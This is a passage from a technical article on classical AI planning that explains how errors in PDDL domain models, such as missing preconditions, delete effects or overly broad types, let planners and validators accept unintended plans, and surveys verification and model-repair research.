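# Modeling errors that lead classical planners to unintended plans

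## Planning models and what it means for a plan to be valid

Automated planning is a branch of artificial intelligence that develops programs, called planners, to find a sequence of actions leading from a given situation to a desired one. Researchers have built planners for logistics, observation scheduling, planetary rovers and spacecraft control. Classical planning, the oldest and simplest form, assumes that the starting situation is completely known, that every action has exactly one result, and that only the actions in the plan change the world.

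A planner's only knowledge of trucks or antennas comes from its domain model. A person writes this model, specifying which actions exist, when each is possible, what it changes and what it costs. If the author forgets to include that driving burns fuel, the planner can return a route that no truck could finish. It will give no error message, because the route satisfies every rule in the model.

### States, actions and plans

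The definitions go back to *STRIPS* (Nilsson and Fikes, 1970), a technical note on a problem solver for a robot that navigated and rearranged objects. That program described the world in first-order logic, but present-day definitions need only sets. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning* (Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso, 2026) defines a planning task as a set F of facts, a set A of actions, an initial state I and a goal G.

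A state is the set of facts that are true at a given moment, for instance that the truck is in Rome and that its tank is half full. An action has four parts:

- its preconditions, the facts that must hold before the action may take place (a negative precondition is a fact that must not hold);
- its add effects, the facts that it makes true;
- its delete effects, the facts that it makes false;
- its cost, a number.

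An action a is applicable in a state s if s contains all of its positive preconditions and none of its negative ones. Applying it produces the successor state

s′ = (s ∖ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

Applying an action to state s removes the facts the action deletes, then inserts the facts it adds. Driving the truck from Rome to Paris removes "truck in Rome" and inserts "truck in Paris".

The order is a convention, and *Duality in STRIPS planning* (2013) applies additions before deletions instead. The two orders give different results only when an action adds and deletes the same fact, as happens if the model lets the truck drive from Rome to Rome. The truck is then in Rome if deletions are applied first, but has no location if they are applied last. Pozanco and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that no action adds and deletes the same fact.

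The goal G is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state, whatever else it contains. A sequence of actions is executable if each action is applicable in the state that the earlier ones produce. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2003) distinguishes executable plans from valid ones, which must also end in a goal state. The cost of a plan is the sum of the costs of its actions, and an optimal plan is a valid plan with the lowest cost.

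### Writing a model in PDDL

The standard language for such models is PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Ghallab, Howe and colleagues (1998) wrote its manual, *PDDL*, for a planning competition held that year. They wanted the language to express the "physics" of a domain, meaning its predicates, its actions and their effects, and left out "advice" about which actions to use for which goals. A PDDL model therefore indicates which plans its author had in mind only through its actions and goal.

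Authors write actions as schemas, with parameters in place of particular objects. This one is a condensed variant of an example by Fox and Long:

```
(:action drive
  :parameters (?v - vehicle ?a ?b - city ?f ?g - level)
  :precondition (and (road ?v ?a ?b) (at ?v ?a)
                     (next ?f ?g) (fuel ?v ?f))
  :effect (and (at ?v ?b) (fuel ?v ?g)
               (not (at ?v ?a)) (not (fuel ?v ?f))))
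```

Names that begin with a question mark are parameters, and the word after each dash gives their type. The preconditions require that the vehicle is in city ?a, that a road open to it leads from ?a to ?b, and that its tank is at a level ?f that has a next lower level ?g. Effects under "not" are delete effects, and the others are add effects. Specifying an action cost would require another line.

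A separate problem description lists the objects, the initial state and the goal. Fox and Long's example has two vehicles, four cities and three fuel levels. Grounding replaces the parameters with objects in every way the types allow, which here turns one schema into 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 = 288 ground actions, such as drive(truck, Rome, Paris, half, empty). At the start, the truck is in Rome with half a tank and the car is in Paris with a full one, and only three of the 288 actions are applicable. The goal is to have the truck in Paris and the car in Rome. The truck can drive directly to Paris, but the car has to go through Berlin to reach Rome, so three actions are enough. Both vehicles finish with empty tanks, which the goal allows.

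Schemas save a great deal of writing. Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati (2025) point out in *A Survey on Model Repair in AI Planning* that, with m packages and n locations, a single predicate for "package at location" stands for m · n separate facts. But a condition missing from the schema is also missing from all 288 ground actions.

Even when a schema is correct, a planner can omit valid actions when grounding it. According to Linköping University's student tutorial *Writing Planning Domains and Problems in PDDL*, some planners skip every ground action that has the same object in two parameters. This is harmless for driving, but on a game board whose rows and columns share the names A to H, it rules out all moves onto the diagonal and can make a solvable problem unsolvable.

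### Two assumptions that fill in the blanks

No author lists everything that is false in a situation, or everything that an action leaves alone. Planning formalisms supply both by default.

Under the closed-world assumption, any fact absent from a state is false, so the initial state in a problem description lists only the true facts. Suppose the vehicle example omitted the line for the truck's road from Rome to Paris. The truck could still reach Berlin, but it would arrive with an empty tank, and no further drive would be applicable. The goal would be unreachable, and a planner would correctly report that no plan exists. An omission can also allow an action that should be ruled out. If a schema has the negative precondition that a road is not flooded, and the initial state omits a flood, the planner treats the road as open.

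Under the persistence assumption, a fact that an action does not mention stays as it was. This was an answer to what logicians call the frame problem. An earlier system by Cordell Green needed special axioms for the relations that each action did not affect, such as one stating that objects stay where they are when the robot moves. After every move in the search, the program might have to prove again that a box was still in the same place. Nilsson and Fikes named only the relations that an action affects and assumed that the rest stayed the same, which drastically reduced the search effort.

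Whoever writes an action must now remember every change it makes. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) gives an example of a change that is easy to miss. Its action for moving the robot across the floor has two parameters, the old position and the new one. The action must also delete the fact that records which way the robot was facing, although neither parameter mentions direction. Without that deletion, the model would still list the old heading after the robot had turned and driven off. Facts that follow from other facts are harder to track. If box 1 is next to box 2 and the robot pushes box 1 away, the "next to" fact must also be deleted, and whoever wrote the push action may never have thought of it. Fikes and Nilsson addressed this by recording, for each derived fact, the basic facts on which it depends.

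PDDL adopted persistence, and Ghallab and colleagues added a comparable rule that an action with no stated preconditions is always executable. None of these defaults has a value for "unknown", so a blank in the model amounts to a definite claim that a fact is false, that an action doesn't change it, or that the action has no preconditions. The planner cannot tell whether the modeler left something out on purpose or by mistake.

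### The written model and the intended model

Fikes and Nilsson distinguished an operator, which the planner applies to its description of the world, from an action routine, which makes the robot move. Every question about model errors concerns how well the two match. The written model is the text the planner receives. The intended model is the one that would correctly describe the relevant part of the world and the modeler's aims.

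The intended model need not be a complete copy of the world. Fox and Long concede that any model of a physical system simplifies it. An omission counts as an error only when it changes which plans are valid or which valid plans are optimal. A delivery model can therefore ignore the color of the truck, but not fuel if trucks can run out of it.

In some domains, the written model and the intended model coincide. Pozanco and colleagues note that planning research has traditionally treated the task as fully specified in advance, which suits games because their rules are clear and fixed. A correct encoding of chess, for example, contains all the rules of the game. A warehouse, however, has no official rule book to copy, and its manager's wishes may not fit into one. Howey, Long and Fox (2004), who worked on planning for space operations, mention in *VAL* goals that no planning language can express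 because they are political, ambiguous, secret or liable to change. In such cases, the people involved know that the written goal differs from the real aims before the planner runs.

When the written model differs from the intended one, the error may be permissive, allowing action sequences that should be invalid, or restrictive, excluding sequences that should be valid. Bercher and colleagues report that modeling errors can leave a system unable to generate plans that would work, cause it to produce plans that do not work, and in the extreme case endanger safety. An unintended plan is one that is valid in the written model but fails in the world or does something the model's author would reject.

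### What planners and validators guarantee

Let Π(M) be the set of valid plans in a model M. A sound planner returns only members of Π(M). An optimal planner returns a lowest-cost member of Π(M), using the costs specified in M. Researchers can prove these strong guarantees for a given algorithm, but the guarantees apply only to M, not to the world.

Optimality also depends on what the model's author wrote, because a plan is optimal only by the measure the model specifies. Fox and Long observe that the same initial state and goal can have different optimal plans under different measures. In a second version of their vehicle example, the actions track fuel use but not distance, so a planner can minimize fuel but not distance. An author who wants a short route but models only fuel will get a plan that is provably optimal for fuel but may cover more distance than necessary.

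A plan validator is a separate program that checks a finished plan. It starts from the initial state, tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then compares the final state with the goal. The validator VAL, by Howey and colleagues, checked several thousand plans in the 2002 international planning competition. Validators can have bugs too. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, found that VAL accepted some incorrect plans and crashed on some correct ones. They then wrote a validator and used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that it exactly implements their formal definition of a valid plan.

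That proof removes one source of doubt, but the validator can still accept a plan that would fail in practice. The verified validator takes a planning problem, which includes the domain model, and a plan. It confirms that the problem is well-formed and that the plan is valid in it. If the model omits fuel, the validator replays the impossible route, finds every stated precondition satisfied, and accepts the plan. The validator checks the planner's search independently, but both use the same model, so mistakes in the model affect both.

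In the 1980s, the logician Vladimir Lifschitz gave conditions under which a plan that is valid in the model is also valid in the world. Abdulaziz and Lammich's *Semantics of AI Planning Languages* includes a machine-checked proof of his result, in the file *Theory Lifschitz_Consistency*. In his account, a real action is a function that takes the actual state of the world to the next one, and it may be undefined where the action is impossible. The written description of the action is sound if five conditions hold in every state that satisfies its preconditions, and each kind of mistake in the description breaks a particular one of these conditions.

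| Condition on the real action | Modeling error that breaks it |
|---|---|
| The action is possible | A missing precondition |
| True facts outside the delete list stay true | A missing delete effect |
| False facts outside the add list stay false | A missing add effect |
| Facts on the add list become true | An add effect that does not happen |
| Facts on the delete list, unless also added, become false | A delete effect that does not happen |

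If the model also describes the initial state correctly, the theorem follows: every plan executable in the model is executable in reality and leads to the state the model predicts.

A model can satisfy all five of the theorem's conditions and still lose good plans, because a needless precondition violates none of them. The theorem does not cover action costs, whether the goal captures what the model's author wanted, or whether the model has a predicate for the thing that went wrong. Someone also has to show that the conditions hold. When Abdulaziz and Lammich apply the theorem to PDDL, they take the "real" action to be the function that the PDDL description itself defines, so the conditions hold automatically. This is a sensible test of whether the formal definitions are consistent with each other. For an actual truck, the real action is what the truck does, and a proof about the PDDL text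 cannot show that the conditions hold for it.

Better search does not correct modeling errors. A stronger planner more reliably finds the optimal plan in the written model, even if that plan is optimal only because the modeler left something out. Because a planner optimizes the model as written, an error in the model becomes an error in the plan, at least when the chosen plan depends on the part that is wrong.

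## Errors that allow too much, and which wrong plans a planner chooses

Let M be the written model and M* the intended one. A permissive error puts sequences into Π(M) that are not in Π(M*), and a restrictive error does the reverse. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025), in *Told You That Will Not Work*, name the sequences themselves: a negative plan is valid in the flawed model and invalid in the intended one, and a positive plan is the reverse. (These names have nothing to do with positive and negative preconditions.)

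Modelers tend to notice a restrictive error because the planner finds no plan, or finds a worse one than the modeler knows is possible. With a permissive error, the planner returns a plan as usual, so nobody has a reason to look for a mistake.

### Errors that can only add plans

Suppose all preconditions and goals are positive, and M differs from M* only because the modeler dropped preconditions or delete effects, or inserted extra add effects. Then every plan valid in M* is also valid in M.

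The proof is by induction along the plan. Take a plan a₁, …, aₙ that is valid in M*, and let s₀, …, sₙ be the states it passes through there. Let t₀, …, tₙ be the states it passes through in M. An asterisk marks the preconditions and effects of an action in M*, so that for every action a

pre(a) ⊆ pre*(a), del(a) ⊆ del*(a), add(a) ⊇ add*(a)

The claim is that each aᵢ is applicable in M and that sᵢ ⊆ tᵢ at every step, so every fact true in the intended model is also true in the flawed one.

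- At the start, both models have the same initial state, so s₀ = t₀.
- Now suppose that sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ tᵢ₋₁. Then pre(aᵢ) ⊆ pre*(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ tᵢ₋₁, so aᵢ is applicable in M. The flawed action removes no more and adds no less than the intended one, which gives sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ ∖ del*(aᵢ)) ∪ add*(aᵢ) ⊆ (tᵢ₋₁ ∖ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ) = tᵢ.
- At the end, G ⊆ sₙ ⊆ tₙ, so the plan reaches the goal in M as well.

Hence Π(M*) ⊆ Π(M). If action costs are the same in both models, the optimal cost in M is no higher than in M*, because M allows every plan that M* allows. The same is true if the initial state lists an extra fact or the goal omits one. Opposite edits, such as an extra precondition or a missing add effect, can only remove plans.

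Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, use this property to repair models. When a flawed model rejects a plan known to work, they consider only the three permissive edits, because any other change to an action could only make the plan harder to execute. If a set of these edits makes the plan valid, adding more of them keeps it valid.

To estimate how far a state is from the goal, many planners deliberately remove every delete effect from the model and look for a plan in what remains. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where “Ignoring Delete Lists” Works*, reports that 12 of the 13 non-optimal planners in the 2004 planning competition used estimates of this kind. In one of the paper's examples, a vehicle has to swap two packages between two places. This takes six actions, but only five without delete effects, because the model still places the vehicle at its starting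 point after it has driven away. The planner uses the five only as an estimate and builds its final plan with the full model. If the modeler forgot the delete effect, the planner has no model that includes it.

### Why negative preconditions change the result

Suppose a robot may enter a building only while the alarm is off. The action "enter" has "alarm on" as a negative precondition, and the action "disarm" deletes "alarm on". If the modeler forgets that delete effect, the alarm stays on in the model after the robot disarms it, and "enter" never becomes applicable. In this case the missing delete effect is a restrictive error, because it rules out the valid plan of disarming and then entering.

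If preconditions can contain negation, the proof fails at the step showing that each action is applicable. Because sᵢ₋₁ ⊆ tᵢ₋₁, the flawed model's state has every fact the intended one has, but it may also have facts the intended one lacks. Hoffmann therefore notes that ignoring delete effects simplifies a task only if its formulas contain no negation.

A standard translation removes the negation by introducing, for each fact B that appears negated, a new fact "not-B" that is true exactly when B is false. A correct "disarm" then deletes "alarm on" and adds "alarm off", which "enter" requires. The forgotten line is therefore two errors, a missing delete effect and a missing add effect. The missing add effect stops the robot from entering. The missing delete effect leaves "alarm on" true after disarming. If testing the siren requires the alarm to be on, the flawed model still allows the test,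 so a single omission produces both positive and negative plans.

Missing preconditions are simpler because omitting one only removes a test. The states along a plan don't change, so every plan that was valid before remains valid, whether the precondition was positive or negative.

### Which of the valid plans comes back

A permissive error can make infinitely many unintended plans valid without the planner ever returning one. An optimal planner's choice depends on the lowest cost of any unintended plan in Π(M) and the lowest cost of any intended one. The planner returns an unintended plan if the first cost is lower and an intended plan if it is higher. If the two costs are equal, the result depends on how the planner breaks ties. When no intended plan exists, the correct result is that the problem has no solution, but an optimal planner will return an unintended plan if Π(M) contains one,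 whatever its cost.

If the optimal cost in M is lower than in M*, every optimal plan in M is a negative plan, because no plan that is valid in M* has a cost that low.

Missing preconditions often have this result. In the intended model, an earlier action must make the precondition true, as refueling does before a long drive. Without the precondition, the planner can leave that action out if it serves no other purpose, and the shortened plan has a lower cost than the original. If the precondition would have held anyway, as it does for a short drive with a full tank, leaving it out of the model changes nothing.

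A permissive error can therefore have no effect until the problem changes. Suppose the lowest-cost intended plan costs 10 and the lowest-cost unintended plan costs 11. An optimal planner returns the intended plan. If a road closure then raises the cost of the best intended plan to 12, the planner returns the unintended one, even though the faulty action is the same as before. Good plans on a handful of test problems are thus weak evidence that a model has no permissive errors.

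A satisficing planner accepts any valid plan without looking for the one with the lowest cost, so whether it returns an unintended plan depends on its search order. Estimates of the kind Hoffmann studied steer the search toward states that appear to be few actions from the goal, and a shortcut that exists only because of a modeling error can lead to such a state. Using a satisficing planner instead of an optimal one therefore doesn't prevent unintended plans. A satisficing planner can even return an unintended plan that costs more than the intended one, which an optimal planner would never do.

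### Unsafe sequences that are not plans

A planner may reject a bad sequence of actions because of its cost, and it also ignores any sequence that fails to reach the goal. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) argues that people who check planning models should also ignore sequences that miss the goal. They usually use a model checker, a program that explores the states a model can reach and looks for a sequence of steps that breaks a stated property.

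Their first example is a microwave oven that should never enter an error state. Starting it with the door open causes an error, so a model checker reports the one-step sequence "start oven" as a violation. But the error state does not lead to a hot meal, so a planner with heating as its goal returns the safe plan "close door, start oven". A modeler who acts on the report may restrict the actions needlessly and turn a harmlessly permissive model into one that is too restrictive. False alarms can also distract from violations that a planner could produce.

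Shrinah and Eder therefore count an unsafe sequence only if it is a non-redundant plan, meaning that it reaches the goal and that no part of it, with the other actions left out, would reach the goal as well. To find such plans, they ask the model checker to refute the formula

¬(F ¬p ∧ F g)

where p is the safety property, g is the goal and F means "at some point". Any sequence that refutes it breaks the safety property at some point and also reaches the goal. They also block all further actions once the goal holds, because a planner would stop there.

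They tried this on a cave-diving domain from the 2014 planning competition. A diver can carry up to four oxygen tanks and uses up one for each swim and each photograph. The goal is to have a photograph of the first location inside the cave and to have the diver back out of the water. The safety property is that the diver must never be inside the cave, away from the entrance, with no full tank to hand. Four checks gave different results:

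| What the check required | What it found |
|---|---|
| Only a breach of the safety property | The diver swims in with one tank and is stranded |
| A breach, and the photograph | The diver takes two tanks, swims in, takes the photograph and is stranded |
| A breach and the full goal, with actions still allowed afterwards | The diver completes the mission, goes back in and is stranded |
| A breach before the full goal is reached | Nothing |

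Shrinah and Eder dismiss the first three findings as sequences no planner would produce for a legitimate goal, but they are too quick to dismiss the second. The actions are the same in all four checks, and the diver survives because half of the goal requires a return to the surface. The person writing the goal can forget that half. If the goal is only the photograph, the fatal plan is also the shortest, because swimming back requires a third tank. Shrinah and Eder acknowledge that the result in the last row holds for one goal and one initial state. A new goal therefore needs a new check.

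An optimal planner satisfies the restriction to non-redundant plans if every action has a positive cost, because removing unneeded actions would lower the plan's total cost. If some actions have zero cost, an optimal plan can include unneeded ones, and a satisficing planner may return a redundant plan whatever the action costs are. Suppose the oven had a reset button. The plan "start oven, reset, close door, start oven" would pass through the error state and still end with a hot meal. It is redundant, because its last two actions are enough, but a sound planner could return it.

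The check that Shrinah and Eder built is stricter than their definition. It blocks actions only after the goal is reached, so it would still report the detour through the reset button. This contradicts their claim that the check returns only non-redundant counterexamples, but it gives a stronger guarantee when the check finds none, because every plan that stops on first reaching the goal is then safe, including plans with pointless detours.

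The extra condition can also make checking slower. In a test with four counters, Shrinah and Eder placed the error at various distances from the start. An ordinary check stops at the first error, but their method had to keep searching for a route to the goal. It therefore examined more states when the error was closer to the start than the goal was.

In *Planning Task Shielding*, Pozanco, Totis and colleagues (2026) take the opposite approach. They make the flawed state the goal, then look for the fewest changes to the actions that make that goal unreachable. For the microwave, that would mean changing the actions until no sequence of them leads to the error state, whatever the user wants to heat. This protection doesn't depend on the user's goal or the planner, but the changes may also rule out useful plans. Both approaches need someone to state what must not happen, using facts the model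 contains. If the model has no fact for fuel, for example, no one can specify that the tank must not be empty.

### Repairing a model with plans that should fail

A modeler who cannot name the unsafe state in advance may still have example plans to use as test cases. If the model's errors are purely permissive, Π(M*) ⊆ Π(M), so every correct plan is also valid in the flawed model. Plans known to work therefore cannot reveal the errors, however many are used, and revealing them requires a sequence that should fail.

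Lin and colleagues built a program that repairs a flawed model using a set of positive plans and a set of negative plans. Each negative plan is marked with the action that should be the first to fail. In robotics, a motion planner can supply this information, for example by finding that the arm cannot reach an object it is supposed to pick up. The program returns a smallest set of edits to preconditions and effects that makes every positive plan valid and every negative plan fail at the marked action.

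For each example that the current model gets wrong, the program lists edits, at least one of which is necessary. For a negative plan, these include adding a precondition to the action that should fail, removing an earlier add effect that enables it, and inserting an earlier delete effect that would disable it. The program then picks a smallest set of edits that includes at least one from every list, tests it, and adds new lists if the edited model still gets an example wrong.

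The main experiment used 15 standard benchmark domains with errors added. In each domain, a randomly chosen fifth of the action schemas each received a permissive error (a dropped precondition, a dropped delete effect or an extra add effect). Another fifth, which could overlap with the first, received the opposite, restrictive errors. A planner generated the examples by searching for plans that were valid in one version of the domain and invalid in the other. This yielded 1 to 62 positive plans and 2 to 120 negative plans per domain. The baseline was the earlier program by Lin, Grastien and Bercher, which uses only positive plans. Both programs ran five times on each domain because there may be several smallest repairs and the choice among them is random.

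They also introduced errors by hand into three small models. Two were versions of Blocksworld, in which a robot arm stacks blocks, and one was Gripper, in which a robot carries balls between rooms. In the table, precision is the share of proposed edits that correct a real error, and recall is the share of errors corrected. The first row averages the published results for the 15 domains.

| Damaged models | Precision, with negative plans | Precision, without | Recall, with negative plans | Recall, without |
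|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 domains, random errors | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Blocksworld, "clear" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Blocksworld, "hand empty" | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| Gripper, "free" | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

In the random-error experiment, negative plans raised recall in 14 of the 15 domains and left it unchanged in the other. Without them, recall never exceeded 0.50, as expected if half of the errors are permissive and correct examples cannot reveal them. Precision did not improve overall. In the results Lin and colleagues report, it was higher in five domains, equal in three and lower in seven, although they write that it was higher in more than half. They attribute the lower values to the random choice among repairs.

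On average, more than half of the errors remained even with both kinds of example, although each repaired model handled every example correctly. The smallest set of edits that satisfies the examples may not restore the intended model.

The handcrafted models show most clearly which errors correct plans cannot reveal. In the first Blocksworld model, three actions no longer required a block to be clear. Every correct plan still worked, so the program without negative plans had nothing to repair. In Gripper, picking up a ball no longer required a free gripper, and dropping one no longer made the gripper free. The missing add effect alone would have made some correct plans fail, but with the precondition also missing, no action needed a free gripper. In the second Blocksworld model, unstacking a block no longer required an empty hand, and stacking one no longer left the hand empty. Picking up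 a block from the table still required an empty hand, so some correct plans failed, which gave the older program evidence of an error. Its scores are what it would get if it found only the missing effect, and did so in three of five runs.

The negative plans in these experiments came from a comparison with the correct model, which a working modeler does not have. In practice, someone has to execute a plan, simulate it or read it critically before it can count as negative. The format also requires an action that should have been impossible, so it does not suit a plan whose steps can all be carried out but whose result nobody wants.

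Lin and colleagues proved that deciding whether k edits are enough to repair a grounded model is NP-complete even when all the examples are negative plans, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. A finite list of negative plans excludes only the sequences on the list, so a modeler might prefer a general rule, such as never letting the robot pick up two objects without putting one down in between. *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL* (Sheng and Bercher, 2026) shows that repairing a model so that all its plans obey such a rule is PSPACE-complete, and most researchers believe PSPACE-complete problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

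The names in a model also give information about what was intended. A planner would behave identically if "pick" were called "action 7", but the name gives a reader a good idea of which preconditions are missing. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave language models the damaged text of 12 of the 15 domains and no example plans. They left out one domain because its names are deliberately misleading. The best language model, GLM 5.2, reached an F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.87, against 0.49 for the symbolic program that uses positive and negative plans. Memorization may explain part of the language model's score, since the benchmark is public. Its repairs also satisfied only 82 percent of the example plans on average, and 6 percent in a domain based on a solitaire game, whereas the symbolic program satisfies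 all of them by construction.

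## Missing preconditions and overly broad types

An action a is missing a precondition when its intended preconditions, pre*(a), include a fact that its written preconditions, pre(a), lack. A planner can then use a in states where the real action would be impossible or would have different effects from those the model lists.

### Taking a block from under a tower

In Blocksworld, the arm can pick a block up from the table, put it down there, unstack it from another block or stack it on one. Picking up looks like this in PDDL:

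```
(:action pick-up
  :parameters (?x)
  :precondition (and (clear ?x) (ontable ?x) (handempty))
  :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (clear ?x))
               (not (ontable ?x)) (not (handempty))))
```

A block is clear if nothing is on top of it and the arm is not holding it. Suppose A is on B, B is on C, C is on the table, and the goal is to hold C. The intended plan has five actions: unstack A, put A down, unstack B, put B down, and pick up C.

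Without "clear" among the preconditions of pick-up, the arm can pick up C immediately, because C is on the table and the hand is empty. This one-action plan is valid in the flawed model however many blocks are on top of C, while the intended plan takes 2n + 1 actions for n blocks.

After this single action, the state contains the facts "A on B", "B on C", "A clear" and "holding C". The arm is holding a block that still has a tower standing on it. A planner cannot detect the problem, because a state is only a set of facts and no fact here is both true and false. The state violates the rule that a held block has nothing on it, but that rule is not written into the model. The correct actions preserve the rule as long as each one keeps its preconditions.

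Later actions can build on the impossible state. If the goal is to have C on A, the intended plan has six actions, but the flawed model allows a plan with two because A is clear and the arm can stack C on it straight away. In the final state, A is on B, B is on C, C is on A, and none of the blocks is on the table.

A real arm might well pull C out, but A and B would fall. The fact "B on C" would then be false, although pick-up does not delete it. Lifschitz's conditions have to hold only in states that satisfy an action's preconditions, so a precondition also limits the states for which the modeler has to describe the action's effects. If pick-up requires the block to be "clear", the modeler does not have to describe falling blocks.

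The damaged action contains a clue to the error: it still deletes "clear" but no longer requires it. In *The Automatic Inference of State Invariants in TIM* (1998), which describes a program that analyzes planning models, Fox and Long assume that every fact an action deletes is also one of its preconditions. A modeler can search for violations of that assumption, although some will be harmless. A harmless one occurs in Dock Worker Robots, a textbook domain with robots, cranes and containers that Wickler discusses in *Using Planning Domain Features to Facilitate Knowledge Engineering* (2011). Its move action deletes the fact that the robot's old location is occupied but does not require it, because the robot's presence there already implies it.

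### The qualification problem

Blocksworld is an invented domain with a few known rules, so a modeler can find every precondition, but no finite list seems complete for real-world actions. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem in *Circumscription* (1980). Crossing a river in a rowboat requires oars and rowlocks that are present, unbroken, and compatible with each other. However many conditions a modeler adds, anyone can think of another, and the rule becomes almost impossible to apply.

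McCarthy also imagines posing the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two. One listener suggests using a bridge upstream, then a helicopter, because the puzzle doesn't exclude them. After hearing the solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak or that a sea monster might swallow it. In planning terms, crossing the bridge is an action missing from the model, and having a boat that doesn't leak is a missing precondition for rowing across.

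McCarthy's proposal was to write that an action succeeds unless something prevents it, and then to assume that the only obstacles are those that follow from the known facts. He called this form of reasoning circumscription. For moving block x onto block y in situation s, the rule is

∀x, y, s: (∀z: ¬prevents(z, move(x, y), s)) → on(x, y, result(move(x, y), s))

Separate statements list the obstacles: one of the two objects is not a block, one of them has something on top of it, or x is too heavy. If the program cannot derive any of these for a move, it concludes that the move will work. It withdraws the conclusion if someone adds facts that imply an obstacle, for example that x is glued to the table and that glue prevents moving.

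A classical planner similarly assumes that an action's listed preconditions are the only possible obstacles to it. McCarthy distinguished between puzzles, where such an assumption works as a rule of inference, and life, where its result is a hypothesis and a cautious program might look for more facts before acting. A classical planner uses the assumption as a rule of inference in every task.

Circumscription would not have protected the tower either. If the modeler had forgotten to list "has something on top of it" as an obstacle, the program would have concluded that the arm could move C. McCarthy acknowledges that the conclusion is only as good as the program's collection of relevant facts.

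A very long list of preconditions can also cause errors. If using a boat requires the fact "oars unbroken", the planner can't use a boat until someone states that fact about it in the problem description, and omitting it is a restrictive error. The modeler can instead write the condition negatively, as "oars not broken", which makes every boat usable by default. But the planner will then use a boat with a broken oar if nobody recorded the damage, just as it would use the flooded road in the first section.

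### Leaving out what does not matter

A natural reply to the qualification problem is that a model needs only the conditions that matter for its tasks. A delivery model, for example, can leave out far-fetched conditions such as the absence of sea monsters.

Omitting a precondition p from an action changes nothing in a given problem if p is true in every state where the action's other preconditions hold, among the states that the resulting model can reach from the initial state. The action is then never applicable in a reachable state where p is false. Even when p can be false, the omission does no harm as long as the planner would not return a plan that takes advantage of it.

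*Using Static Graphs in Planning Domains to Understand Domain Dynamics* (Wickler, 2013) gives an example from Dock Worker Robots, where a robot may move to an adjacent location only if that location is unoccupied. With a single robot, a modeler can drop this condition because the only occupied location is the robot's own. With several robots, the condition prevents collisions. If two robots in adjacent locations have to swap places and have nowhere else to go, the task has no solution. Without the condition, however, a planner returns a two-move plan whose first move drives one robot into the other.

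Whether a condition matters depends on all the problems people will later pose, and the modeler may know only the first few. For example, adding a second robot to the problem description can make the domain model wrong even though no one has edited it.

Whether a modeler can omit a precondition also depends on whether the plan can make it false. A modeler can leave out the oars if someone inspects them before each trip and no action can break or remove them. Checking "clear" only at the start is not enough, because stacking a block changes which blocks are clear.

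The reply is weakest when the modeler judges relevance by imagining sensible plans. A person asked how to pick up a block may not mention the tower, because nobody would try to take the bottom block first. A planner does not rule out such plans unless the model does, and in the example above the lowest-cost plan is one no person would have considered. Modelers can therefore easily omit conditions that people never have to think about, and some of these conditions rule out very low-cost plans.

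Repair tools can restore an omitted condition only if the planning model can express it. In their experiments, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher instructed the language models not to introduce new predicates. Under this rule, a repair could put "clear" back into the preconditions of pick-up, since other Blocksworld actions use it, but could not make rowing require intact rowlocks if the boat model had no predicate for them.

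### Types as preconditions

The drive action in the first section declared its parameter ?v to be a vehicle. The modeler could have written "vehicle(?v)" as a precondition instead and listed every vehicle in the initial state. Such a precondition is static, meaning that no action can make it true or false. *Artificial Intelligence* (Russell and Norvig, 2010) defines its action for flying a plane this way, with preconditions that p is a plane and that both places are airports. *Concise finite-domain representations for PDDL planning tasks* (Helmert, 2009) describes a translator that first turns all types into predicates of this kind.

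A type that is too broad is therefore a missing precondition. If the modeler writes "object" where only an aircraft should fit, the action lacks the precondition "aircraft(?x)". As with any missing precondition, the mistake can add plans but cannot remove any. (This applies to the parameters of actions. Inside a condition such as "every package is sealed", replacing "package" with "object" makes the condition harder to satisfy.)

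Fox and Long show that omitting a type is harmless in some actions but not in others. Their drive action requires its vehicle to be fuelled, so a package cannot drive even if the modeler omits the type, because no package is ever fuelled. Their fly action requires only that the thing flying is at the place of departure, so a package can fly if the type is missing. Suppose a package and an aircraft are both in London and the package has to reach Paris. The intended plan is to load the package, fly the aircraft and unload the package, but the untyped model allows a plan that flies the package there in a single action.

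When the preconditions already exclude meaningless actions, leaving out types increases computing time but doesn't change which plans are valid. For one such domain, a small rocket domain with p packages, Fox and Long report that their planner built 4(p + 1) ground actions with types and (p + 3)²(p + 5) + 2p without them. With four packages, the number of ground actions rises from 20 to 449 when types are left out.

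Types can also rule out intended actions. In their explanation, Fox and Long give a typed version of drive that declares the place of departure to be a package. Read literally, this declaration prevents any rocket from leaving, because rockets are at locations, not at packages.

A missing space can cause both kinds of error at once. Linköping University's *Troubleshooting* page for students gives this example:

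```
crate1 crate2 -crate
uav1 uav2 - uav
```

The modeler meant to declare two crates and two drones. Because no space follows the first dash, "-crate" counts as the name of a third object, and all five objects on the two lines become drones. An action for flying drones now accepts crates, and an action for loading crates has no crates to load. The parser the university recommends for checking files does not report the mistake, and some planners parse the line as the modeler intended, so the file's meaning depends on the planner.

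### Loading a truck into itself

How far the other preconditions make up for missing types is easiest to see by counting. Take a problem with 4 packages, 2 trucks and 6 locations, and this action:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?p ?t ?l)
  :precondition (and (at ?p ?l) (at ?t ?l))
  :effect (and (in ?p ?t) (not (at ?p ?l))))
```

If ?p must be a package, ?t a truck and ?l a location, there are 4 × 2 × 6 = 48 bindings, or ways to fill the parameters. Without types, any of the 12 objects can fill any parameter, which gives 12³ = 1,728 bindings.

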